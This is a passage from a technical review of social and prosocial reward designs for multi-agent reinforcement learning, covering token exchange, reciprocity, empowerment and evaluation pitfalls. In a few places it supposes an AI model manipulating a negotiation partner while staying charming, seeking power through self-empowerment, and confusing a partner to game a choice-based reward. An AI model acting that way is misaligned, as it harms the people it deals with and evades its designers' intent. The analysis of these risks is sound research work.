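Collins (2025) describes another possible link in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of doctoral research. He trained agents to forage for survival and gave them a penalty, similar to guilt, whenever they could have helped another agent with little loss to themselves but did not. These agents learned the best cooperative strategies from less experience than ordinary agents. The rules for when an agent should help were specific to that game. Collins is trying to replace them with empowerment, so that an agent could work out for itself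 when it can make a difference, but he reports no results for that version yet. In such a design, an agent that could influence others would be expected to help them, rather than be rewarded for having that influence.

### Letting evolution choose the weights

The best weights differ between games, so *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used an evolutionary search to find them for Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a neural network with just two hidden units that turned the smoothed rewards of all five players into an extra reward. The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the slower evolutionary search copied and slightly altered the reward networks that did well.

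The results depended on how the search scored reward networks. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, scored by that agent's return. With randomly assembled groups, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a social reward, whose total return was about zero. In Harvest they did only moderately better. Selecting on individual return doesn't favour generosity, because a generous agent gives up some of its own return while its partners get most of the benefit.

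In another version, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, which the search selected based on the group's total return. These groups did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-tuned inequality-averse agents in both games. Each agent's policy still competed on its own return, so only the reward network needed group-level selection.

Separate reward networks worked when a matchmaker grouped the most cooperative agents together. Agents with no social reward did as badly with matchmaking as without it. The method also requires a reliable record of who has cooperated. Wang and colleagues got this record from the simulator, but agents in the real world would usually lack one.

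The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two final weights was close to zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that it was enough for each agent to find others' rewards rewarding, which amounts to a generosity term. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which they interpret as a more complex motive that guards against over-harvesting. The difference between the games fits the earlier finding that inequality-averse agents needed different penalties in each, but two weights are limited evidence for these interpretations.

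The search selected the shared networks only by total return. Even when that total was high, equality in Cleanup was unstable and generally lower than in Harvest. The networks received only rewards as input, so they could have evolved something like generosity or inequality aversion but not a reward for causal influence. Adding each agent's influence reward as an input would directly test whether the evolved networks use it.

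Evolution still leaves the weights fixed after training. For future work, Collins suggests using one policy that takes the weights as an input, so that the operator could make an agent more generous or more cautious without retraining it.

### Bonuses that don't scale with rewards

The influence reward is measured in nats, while the other terms are in points. If every payoff at the gate were ten times larger, the task, generosity and inequality terms would all grow tenfold, but the influence reward for opening would still be 0.368. With all the terms included and η = 0.9, doing nothing would then earn 28.5 and opening would earn 27.368. The designer would have to raise w above 4.08 to make opening the better choice again, even though the dilemma itself had not changed.

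Methods in which agents send each other reward tokens provide experimental evidence of this problem. The best-known is MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), which Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. At every step, each agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends its neighbours a token worth x points of reward. Each neighbour then checks whether its own reward plus the token leaves it at least as well off as it expected. If so, it sends x back. Otherwise it sends −x, which penalises the first agent.

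A token can be too small or too large. In Coins, suppose one agent takes its partner's coin, which costs the partner 2 points, and sends a token of 1. The token doesn't make up for the loss, so the partner sends back −1. A token of 8 would more than make up for it, so the partner would send back +8, giving the first agent a large net gain from taking the coin.

The right size, x, depends on the payoffs, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. T is the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from being exploited. MATE changes the payoff to R + 2x for mutual cooperation, T − x for exploiting a cooperator and S + x for being exploited. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if x ≥ (T − R)/3, and against a defector if x ≥ P − S. With the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 1 and 0), x must be at least 1 to meet both conditions.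 If all the payoffs are ten times larger, x must be at least 10.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method with no fixed token. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the number it received. The sender adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector earns 4 and its partner has been earning 0, the reply is −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and its partner with 4. The table shows the agent's reward under each method.

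| Outcome for the agent | Game | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE | Game × 10 | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 39 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With DRIVE, cooperating gives an agent a higher reward whatever its partner does, at either payoff scale. In this game, each agent in effect trains on its partner's payoff, which is an extreme form of generosity. An ordinary generosity weight also needs no adjusting when all payoffs grow by the same factor, and neither do the inequality penalty weights, because they multiply differences in reward. In a mixed reward, only the influence weight w would need adjusting.

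Rescaling the agent's total reward, as many training programs do automatically, is not enough either. Altmann and colleagues point out in an extended abstract of the same work that this scales the game's rewards and the social bonus together, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A designer would instead have to tie w to the typical size of the task reward.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, over 20 runs per method. With constant rewards, it did about as well as MATE in Coins and Harvest. They then changed the size of the rewards during training, either raising them steadily to five times their original size or shrinking them to about 2 per cent of it. Neither change affected DRIVE much. Under a fluctuating schedule, it did worse only briefly, when rewards passed close to zero. MATE kept its level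 of cooperation only in Harvest under the steady increase. Elsewhere it did much worse than before, and in some cases worse than agents with no social reward.

Inequality aversion also did badly in these tests, but the scale of the payoffs doesn't obviously explain why. The researchers used a = 5 and b = 0.05, weights that Hughes and colleagues had found for Cleanup and Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the penalty for being ahead makes exploitation worse than mutual cooperation only if b is above 0.25, and multiplying the payoffs by ten doesn't change that threshold.

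DRIVE depends on truthful reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could penalise a cooperator. Their proof also assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. If only one agent's rewards rise, DRIVE could have the same problem that Demir and colleagues found with inequality aversion.

### Finding a token size during training

Even when rewards are constant, the best token value is hard to predict. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tried values from 0 to 8 in Coins, with five runs each. A token of 1 worked well in the ordinary game but failed when they scaled the rewards down. With more agents, the best value they tried was 1.5, and a narrower range of values worked.

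The agents also needed equal tokens. Pairs cooperated when both agents used 1 or both used 2, but they cooperated less when one used 1 and the other 2, and wider gaps reduced cooperation further. The researchers describe the result as a manipulative form of cooperation, in which the agent with the large token strongly affects a partner that can do little in return. A group of agents with different influence weights might have the same problem, since some would have much more reason than others to change their partners' behaviour.

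MEDIATE adjusts the token automatically. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every round of training based on how its estimate of future reward has changed. The agents then average their tokens through a protocol that hides the individual values. Over eight runs, the researchers compared two versions of MEDIATE with one that adjusts tokens without averaging them.

| Method | Share of own coins, two agents, small rewards | Share of own coins, six agents | Harvest return |
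|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, starting each adjustment from the shared average | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1,212 |
| MEDIATE, starting each adjustment from the agent's own value | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1,232 |
| Adjusted tokens without averaging | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1,204 |
| MATE with a token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1,177 |
| No tokens | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1,220 |

Agents without tokens behaved as if they ignored colour, picking up their own coins about half the time in a pair and a sixth of the time in a group of six. Averaging mattered most in the larger group, where adjusted tokens achieved almost nothing without it. Even with the best method in the group of six, half the coins went to the wrong agent, and results varied widely between runs. In Harvest, agents without tokens did about as well as the rest, so those scores are weak evidence about the methods.

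### "Social influence" in SI-MATE

*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (SI-MATE; Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026), a two-page student abstract, combines a variable token with a self-imposed penalty. Each agent has an improvement signal, which shows how much better or worse the last step was than the agent expected. SI-MATE adds up the signals of an agent and its neighbours and defines "social influence" as the change in that sum since the previous step. Despite the similar name, this differs from the influence reward because it does not estimate what a neighbour would have done if the agent had acted differently.

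The change in the sum matters only when the agent has just earned a positive reward. If the sum rose or stayed the same, the agent sends its neighbours a token of that size. If it fell, the agent's own reward drops by twice as much.

Suppose nothing happened in Coins at the previous step, and ignore changes in expected future reward. An agent that takes a partner's coin gains 1 while the partner loses 2, so their combined reward falls by 1. The agent receives a penalty of 2 and ends up with −1. If it takes a coin of its own colour, their combined reward rises by 1 and it sends a token of 1 instead.

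The measure can also penalize the wrong agent. If two agents each took one of their own coins at the previous step and only one does so now, the sum falls from 2 to 1. The agent that took its own coin this time receives a penalty of 2, although it harmed nobody.

In Coins with four agents, SI-MATE achieved a collective return 50 per cent higher than MATE with a token of 1 over five trials. It only slightly outperformed MATE with a hand-tuned token of 1.5, so most of the improvement came from a better token size, which a simple search could also find. However, SI-MATE learned faster than both versions of MATE.

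When the researchers removed the self-punishment, the agents became uncooperative, so the variable token was not enough by itself, much as influence alone was not enough at the gate. The researchers did not test self-punishment with a fixed token, so we don't know whether the variable token was necessary. Self-punishment may have produced most of the cooperation.

### Goals and relationships in language models

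Training rewards for language models can also combine several social terms, but the terms are less exact. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses a test environment called SOTOPIA to train models for conversations in which each participant has a goal. It scores the model on achieving its goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, like the mixed reward for game-playing agents.

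*Sotopia-RL* scores each utterance separately instead of giving one score to the whole conversation because, as in Cleanup, it can be hard to connect an action with a later result. A negotiator might make a good offer early and a rude remark near the end, and a single final score would reward or penalise both. The paper reports that scoring individual utterances and using several dimensions were both critical for stable and effective training.

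The relationship score in *Sotopia-RL* resembles a prosocial term, but like the other extra scores, it is there to help the model achieve its goal. Generosity and inequality aversion depend on what the partner gains, and a pleasant conversation can still leave the partner with a bad deal. A model that talks a buyer into overpaying while staying charming could score well on both its goal and the relationship. To rule that out, the reward would also need to measure how well the buyer did.

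## Rewarding influence that benefits the partner

The influence reward described earlier gives an agent as much credit for blocking a gate as for opening it, so the designer has to add a prosocial term large enough to make opening the better choice. Other designs include whether the influence helps or harms the partner in the measurement itself, by rewarding an agent for how it changes what its partner earns or is able to do.

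### Reciprocators

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao train agents called Reciprocators to return both help and harm. They argue that a purely prosocial agent cannot regulate partners that exploit it. A Reciprocator's training reward therefore depends on how its partner has treated it so far.

For a Reciprocator k and its partner j, the calculation has three steps.

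1. The program estimates k's expected return given what both agents just did. It then subtracts the return that k would have expected on average across all the actions j might have taken. The difference, v_{j→k}, is j's effect on k. The same calculation in the other direction gives v_{k→j}, k's effect on j.
2. The program updates a running balance, B, by adding j's effect on k and subtracting k's effect on j.
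3. It multiplies the balance from before the move by k's effect on j. This product, times the weight w, is k's extra reward.

$$B^{t} = B^{t-1} + v_{j\to k}^{t} - v_{k\to j}^{t}, \qquad \text{training reward}_k^{t} = r_k^{t} + w\,B^{t-1}\,v_{k\to j}^{t}.$$

Agent k earns extra reward for helping j when the balance is positive, meaning k has received more than it has given, and for harming j when the balance is negative.

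In the gate example from the previous section, the partner earned 3 points if k opened the gate, 0 if k blocked it and 1.5 if k did nothing. Since k took each action equally often, the partner's average was 1.5 points. Subtracting this average gives k's effect on the partner, which is +1.5 for opening the gate, −1.5 for blocking it and 0 for doing nothing.

On any single move, the average doesn't depend on k's choice, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. In effect, the Reciprocator has a generosity weight η equal to w × B, which changes from move to move. With w = 1 and a balance of 3, a partner's point counts three times as much as k's own. At a balance of −3, k gains 3 points of training reward for every point its partner loses.

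### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

This example uses the earlier payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0), ignores effects on later rounds, and assumes that both agents have been cooperating half the time. Cooperating always gives the other player 3 points more than defecting, so compared with the average, cooperation has an effect of +1.5 and defection −1.5. The table uses w = 1.

| Round | Partner | Reciprocator | Task reward | Balance before | Extra reward | Balance after |
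|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 4 | −3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After round 1, the Reciprocator's balance falls by 3 because it has both suffered harm and given help. In round 2, it earns 8.5 in total for retaliating, compared with −1.5 for cooperating. Retaliating also brings the balance back to zero, while cooperating would have left it at −3.

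By round 3, the balance is zero and so is the extra reward, whatever the Reciprocator does. Defecting would earn it 4 points instead of 3 and raise the balance to 3. The Reciprocator would then receive an extra 4.5 points in every round of mutual cooperation, because the two agents' effects cancel out and the balance stays at 3. The formula gives the agent a reason to raise the balance by defecting and then cooperate, as long as its partner keeps cooperating.

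These numbers shrink as the agents become predictable. If the partner always cooperates, its cooperation no longer differs from its average behaviour, so its measured effect is zero. Consistent cooperation then stops earning credit, much as a predictable action stops earning the original influence reward. Zhou and colleagues slow this decline by estimating the average from stored episodes, which also makes it harder for a partner to shift the average by behaving badly.

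The extra reward also depends heavily on the size of the payoffs, because it multiplies two quantities measured in points. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the task reward in round 2 would be 40, but the extra reward would be 450. The designer would have to divide w by ten to restore the original trade-off.

### Opponent shaping

A Reciprocator receives its extra reward within a game, for returning what its partner has done. Opponent shaping explicitly trains an agent to influence how its partner learns. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) calculates how its policy will affect the partner's next learning update, which requires access to the partner's policy or learning gradients, or a good model of them. MFOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) needs no such access. It treats a whole series of games as one long episode and learns by trial and error how its behaviour changes its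 partner, but it has to practise on partners it can repeatedly reset. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gives agents an added ability to send each other rewards. Zhou and colleagues regard the Reciprocator as a simpler way to achieve the same kind of influence, since a partner that earns more after cooperating should learn to cooperate more often. However, opponent shaping need not benefit the partner, as their tests of MFOS illustrate.

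### Results for Reciprocators

In the first test, agents learned to play an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma using an exact formula for their expected scores. Steady mutual cooperation gave a payoff of about −1, and steady mutual defection gave −2.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | Selfish | −1.03 | −1.06 |
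| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator | MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| MFOS | Selfish | −0.65 | −1.88 |

Pairing a selfish learner with a Reciprocator brought both agents close to full cooperation. MFOS did slightly better than the Reciprocator when the two were paired, but it exploited the selfish learner far more severely than the Reciprocator did.

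In a version with sampled games, Reciprocators also taught selfish learners to cooperate, but their own cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The researchers use the formula to explain why. Once the partner cooperates predictably, its measured effect fades, so the task reward dominates and the Reciprocator starts to exploit it. This exploitation creates a debt, which means further harm is penalized, and the Reciprocator cooperates again. They illustrate the cycle with a single representative run.

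The Coins experiments used eight random seeds. Selfish learners paired with a Reciprocator came to prefer their own coins, and both agents earned positive rewards. Those paired with MFOS instead collected fewer coins because MFOS reached the coins first. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in an earlier study of LOLA agents that had to model their partners.

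The result with selfish learners is more informative, because giving both agents a reciprocal reward changes the game for both of them. All these tests involved pairs of agents that could see the full state of the game, including each other's rewards. The researchers chose w by hand, using 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Coins.

### Can reciprocity sustain a feud?

Zhou and colleagues subtract the Reciprocator's own effect from the balance to prevent the drawn-out retaliation that tit-for-tat players can fall into. Without the subtraction, each balance would fall by 1.5 every round that both agents defected, and the rewards for further harm would keep growing.

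Because of the subtraction, whatever one agent adds to its balance, the other subtracts from its own. If their estimates agree, the balances are always exact opposites, so the reciprocal term can't reward both agents for doing harm at the same time. After an unprovoked defection, for example, one agent has a balance of −3 and the other has 3, so the victim earns extra reward for retaliating and the offender earns extra reward for making amends.

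This safeguard depends on the agents agreeing about how much each has harmed the other. Suppose each agent judges the harm it suffers to be 2 but the harm it causes to be 1.5. Every round of mutual defection then lowers both balances by 0.5, and both agents earn growing rewards for continuing to defect. Paired Reciprocators scored highly, which shows that such feuds are not inevitable, but those agents saw the whole game and had little reason to disagree. It would be more revealing to test agents that each see only part of the game or sometimes misread the other's move.

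### Empowerment

Reciprocators need to estimate their partners' returns, but an assistant often doesn't know what a person is trying to achieve. It could instead make the person better able to reach whatever goal they have. Empowerment measures that ability as the most that a sequence of actions could reveal about the state T steps later:

$$\text{empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:T})} I(a_{1:T};\, S_T \mid s).$$

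I is the mutual information from the earlier section, s is the current state and S_T is the later one. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what someone could do, not what they usually do. If every action sequence leads to a single guaranteed state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D. If the person starts in a closed room, opening B and C raises the number of places they can reach from one to three, counting the room itself. Their empowerment rises from 0 to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well doesn't increase it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

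An agent can also maximise its own empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* compares the two objectives using two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent turned one pendulum, and its empowerment was its control over that pendulum's angle. The agents used the equations of motion to choose actions that increased empowerment, rather than learning by trial and error.

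When both agents maximised their own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. When the right-hand agent maximised its partner's empowerment instead, the partner got upright across a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not under the selfish objective.

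It therefore matters a great deal whose empowerment an agent is trained to maximise. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent, and say that their method avoids this because it targets the human's empowerment. This removes the direct incentive to seek power, but an indirect one could remain. In the pendulum experiment, a stronger helper could do more for its partner, so a helper able to increase its own strength might have a reason to do so.

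### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues add a person's empowerment to an assistant's training reward, alongside general aims such as avoiding collisions. They first tested this reward with a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The alternative method, goal inference, estimates the person's destination from their movements. This table shows results from 100 trials in which blocks surrounded the person in the middle of a grid.

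| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant had the right candidate goals. When it guessed wrongly, it sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed stuck. Maximising empowerment avoided this, but the route was slower.

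The researchers then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for live training, so the program simulated ten random continuations from each state and rewarded the copilot based on how widely the final positions varied.

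Each person played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one that had no empowerment bonus, and the order varied between participants. The empowerment copilot raised the landing rate from 17 to 33 per cent (p < 0.0001). Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

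This is good evidence that the bonus helped people perform a task, but weaker evidence that it increased their autonomy. Some players said they gained stability but lost some control over the side thrusters. The person and the copilot steered the same craft, so the bonus measured the range of positions the craft could reach and couldn't isolate the person's control.

### Giving another agent more choice

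Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by observation, without a simulator for testing another agent's possible actions. They proposed three measures of the other agent's choice:

- Discrete choice counts the states it can reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice measures how varied its state is likely to be after those steps, given how it normally behaves.
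- Immediate choice measures how varied its next action is likely to be.

"Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards" pretrained a leader agent to pursue a goal, froze its policy, and rewarded a helper agent only for giving the leader more choice. In a small grid world, a helper that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, which let the leader reach an apple. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward.

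In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this was because the leader's choice changed constantly, which gave the helpers frequent feedback, while the reward signalled a failure only when a pursuer caught the leader. The foraging and tag experiments used immediate choice, which the program calculated directly from the leader's policy. No people took part, so the results don't show whether a helper could estimate a person's choices well enough to help them.

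### When more options don't help

In another grid, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the leader could reach it without help. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few choices in a dead end. Looking further ahead and giving more weight to the future prevented this. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method at three planning horizons, and it failed at least one of the two grid tasks at each. It opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but at that horizon it also blocked the corridor.

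Lunar Lander showed a similar conflict when the empowerment bonus was too large. The copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft could not land. Reaching a goal often means giving up other options, and an assistant rewarded only for keeping options open can interfere with this.

Immediate choice also fails to distinguish freedom from indecision. Suppose a leader has five possible moves. If it chooses the best one 90 per cent of the time and the other four are equally likely, its immediate choice is about 0.67 bits. If it doesn't know which move is best and picks at random, its immediate choice is 2.32 bits. A helper that could confuse the leader would therefore earn more reward for doing it.

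Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that choice is only a proxy for welfare. They justify using it with a theorem by Turner and colleagues: in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most possible goals keep more options open. This gives reason to expect a helper to be useful even when it knows nothing about someone's goal, but doesn't guarantee that it will help any particular person. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid world, for instance, an assistant that had wrongly blocked the goal could switch to empowerment and move the block away.

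### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied empowerment to language models that suggest code. Their method, Empower, trains a model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It selects training examples in advance, so the model receives no reward for empowerment during training.

The program picks a point in existing code and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) is. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3, the running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.27. At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

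The information that a programmer's next token carries about the future program is at most the token's own uncertainty, so predictable text gives the programmer little empowerment. But an unpredictable choice doesn't necessarily give the programmer much empowerment either. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

In simulations, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. An assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more than doubled the share of problems solved with the strongest alternative. The example solutions used for training also came from a language model, so these results depend on how closely its code resembles a person's.

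Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
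| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). People clearly preferred the Empower assistant, but it made fewer and shorter suggestions, so they may have liked it because it interrupted them less rather than because it stopped at important decisions. Comparing it with an assistant that makes equally short and infrequent suggestions would separate these explanations. The reported measures cover preferences and editing, but not whether people solved more problems.

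The study set the threshold for a continuation's total probability at about 6 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the main simulations. Even this looser threshold favours fairly predictable text, because a 20-token suggestion needs an average probability of about 87 per cent per token to reach it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person can disempower a bystander. In its example, the bystander's actions lead to various future states without assistance, but to the same state once the assistant has learned to help the user. The paper uses effective empowerment, which measures how much control people have, given how they actually behave.

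Suppose a robot could clear a user's path by stacking boxes outside a neighbour's door. The user could then reach eight rooms instead of two, a gain of 2 bits of empowerment, while the neighbour could reach two instead of four, a loss of 1 bit. A robot that considers only the user's empowerment will move the boxes, and so will one that maximises the sum, because the total rises by 1 bit. As with generosity, the total can rise even when one person loses. To stop the robot from moving the boxes, the designer would have to weight each bit the neighbour loses more than twice as heavily as each bit the user gains.

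The multi-agent empowerment experiments include an extreme case in a simulated flock, where empowerment meant an agent's control over its own direction. When 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions and kept more control than in an ordinary flock, where all agents end up aligned. In a flock of 100, 99 agents instead maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the flock, while the others aligned with one another and gave up control over their own direction.

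## Tests with artificial agents and unfamiliar partners

Suppose a group of agents trained on a full mixed reward earns four times as much as a group trained on task reward alone. The mixture works in that game, but one of its terms might have produced nearly all the gain.

### A factorial test

A factorial design trains agents on every combination of the reward terms, which gives eight conditions if inequality aversion counts as one term. The returns below are invented.

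| Social terms in the reward | Collective return |
|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 100 |
| Influence | 150 |
| Generosity | 300 |
| Inequality aversion | 200 |
| Influence and generosity | 320 |
| Influence and inequality aversion | 260 |
| Generosity and inequality aversion | 390 |
| All three | 400 |

The full mixture scores 300 points higher than the task reward alone, but removing influence from the mixture lowers the score by only 10. Influence looks more useful as the only addition to the task reward, where it adds 50 points. Across the four pairs of conditions that differ only in influence, it adds 35 on average. Comparing only the first and last conditions would not show how much influence contributes.

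The design also shows whether terms reinforce each other. Generosity alone adds 200 points and inequality aversion alone adds 100, so together they should reach 400 if their effects are independent. They reach 390, so there is no sign of reinforcement.

Eight conditions may not be enough, because the penalties for being ahead and for being behind worked best in different games. Testing the two penalties separately would double the number of conditions to 16.

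Training runs also vary by chance. If returns in each condition have a standard deviation of 100 points, and each condition has five runs, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 63. A gap of 10 points could then easily be due to chance. Averaging over all four pairs of conditions compares 20 runs with influence to 20 without, which cuts the standard error to about 32. A factorial test therefore uses runs efficiently, since every run helps to estimate the effect of every term. Checking whether two terms reinforce each other means comparing four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many runs per condition to be as precise as a simple difference.

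All conditions should give agents the same inputs and networks, even where a term's weight is zero, because extra inputs alone can raise returns. They should also use the same random seeds, so each condition starts from the same networks and maps. Runs with the same seed drift apart once the agents act differently, so sharing seeds removes only part of the noise, but it stops researchers from picking favourable seeds for one condition.

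Most published ablations leave out some of the combinations. The SI-MATE study, for instance, never tried self-punishment with a fixed token.

### Reporting the best settings

A mixed reward has more weights to tune than a plain one, which gives more chances to find a good result by luck. Jaques and colleagues report the best values of three settings for their task-reward agents and eleven for the agents that influenced others through messages. They searched the shared settings equally, but the influence agents had eight more to search.

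A new reward term that does nothing can still appear to help if its designer searches over many weights. Suppose the designer tries 50 weights with five runs each and compares the best with a single setting of the task reward. With the same spread between runs as before, the best of the 50 averages will typically beat the baseline by about 100 points. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the variation between runs of the chosen setting. Jaques and colleagues also plotted their five best settings, which makes one lucky setting a less likely explanation, but all five were still selected for their high scores.

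A better procedure is to give every condition the same number of trials, pick the best setting for each, retrain it on seeds that the search did not use, and report the results of those runs. The full mixture may still look worse than it is, because 50 trials explore four weights less thoroughly than one. Reporting how the best score grows with the number of trials would show whether the search had gone on long enough.

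### When a failed agent raises the score

A simple calculation shows how collective return can rise, as in some of Jaques and colleagues' Harvest runs, when one agent never learns to pick apples. Say a map starts with 100 apples and regrows at most 2 per step, and each active agent picks one apple every two steps. Four agents take 2 apples per step, which the map can replace. Five take 2.5, so the stock shrinks by at least half an apple per step and runs out within 200 steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, the totals are:

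| Measure | Four agents pick, one never does | All five pick |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 2,000 | 500 at most |
| Equality | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Collective return × equality | 1,600 | 500 at most |
| Lowest individual return | 0 | 100 at most |

The failure raises collective return, and multiplying that return by equality, the other check that Jaques and colleagues used, barely corrects for this. Only the lowest individual return shows the problem.

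Jaques and colleagues discarded such runs, following a practice they attribute to Hughes and colleagues. They had good reason to, since those runs would have made the agents look more cooperative than they were. But the remaining runs don't show how often each method fails. If one method loses an agent in one run out of ten and another in five out of ten, the two could still have the same average over the remaining runs. Jaques and colleagues explain why they removed the runs but don't say how many they removed for each method.

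The social reward itself can cause the failure, as inequality aversion did with the low-reward Harvest agents in Demir and colleagues' study. Discarding runs with inactive agents would have hidden that finding. It is safer to keep every run, report the failure rate separately, and include the lowest individual return alongside collective return and equality.

Researchers also have to calculate equality within each run. If a different one of five agents gets a low return in each of five runs, averaging each agent's return across the runs first makes the five agents' returns look equal.

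### Partners from another training run

If all the agents in a group trained together, even a perfect factorial test shows only that they can cooperate with one another. They may have settled on habits that unfamiliar partners don't share. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid game in which two agents start on opposite sides and have to move to different green squares. In one training run, the red agent may learn to go up while the blue one goes down, and in another they may learn the reverse. Each pair does well, but a red agent from the first run and a blue agent from the second will both head for the upper square.

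Cross-play, a common test of how agents handle unfamiliar partners, pairs agents trained separately from different random seeds. It is a fairly easy test because the partners were trained with the same method and may behave similarly. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods.

Each term of a mixed reward may lead to behavior that works poorly with unfamiliar partners. An influence agent's movements signal that apples are present only to partners that have learned what the movements mean. A selfish stranger can easily exploit generous agents. A Reciprocator relies on its partner learning from punishment, but many unfamiliar partners will have stopped learning. Scores from the original group may not reveal any of these weaknesses.

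### Melting Pot

DeepMind built the Melting Pot games to test agents among strangers. In Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a test scenario has two parts. The "substrate" is the game's map and rules, where agents may train as much as they like. The "background population" consists of ready-made players that the agents meet only in the test, when they can no longer learn. The main score is the average return of the m agents under test, leaving out everyone else:

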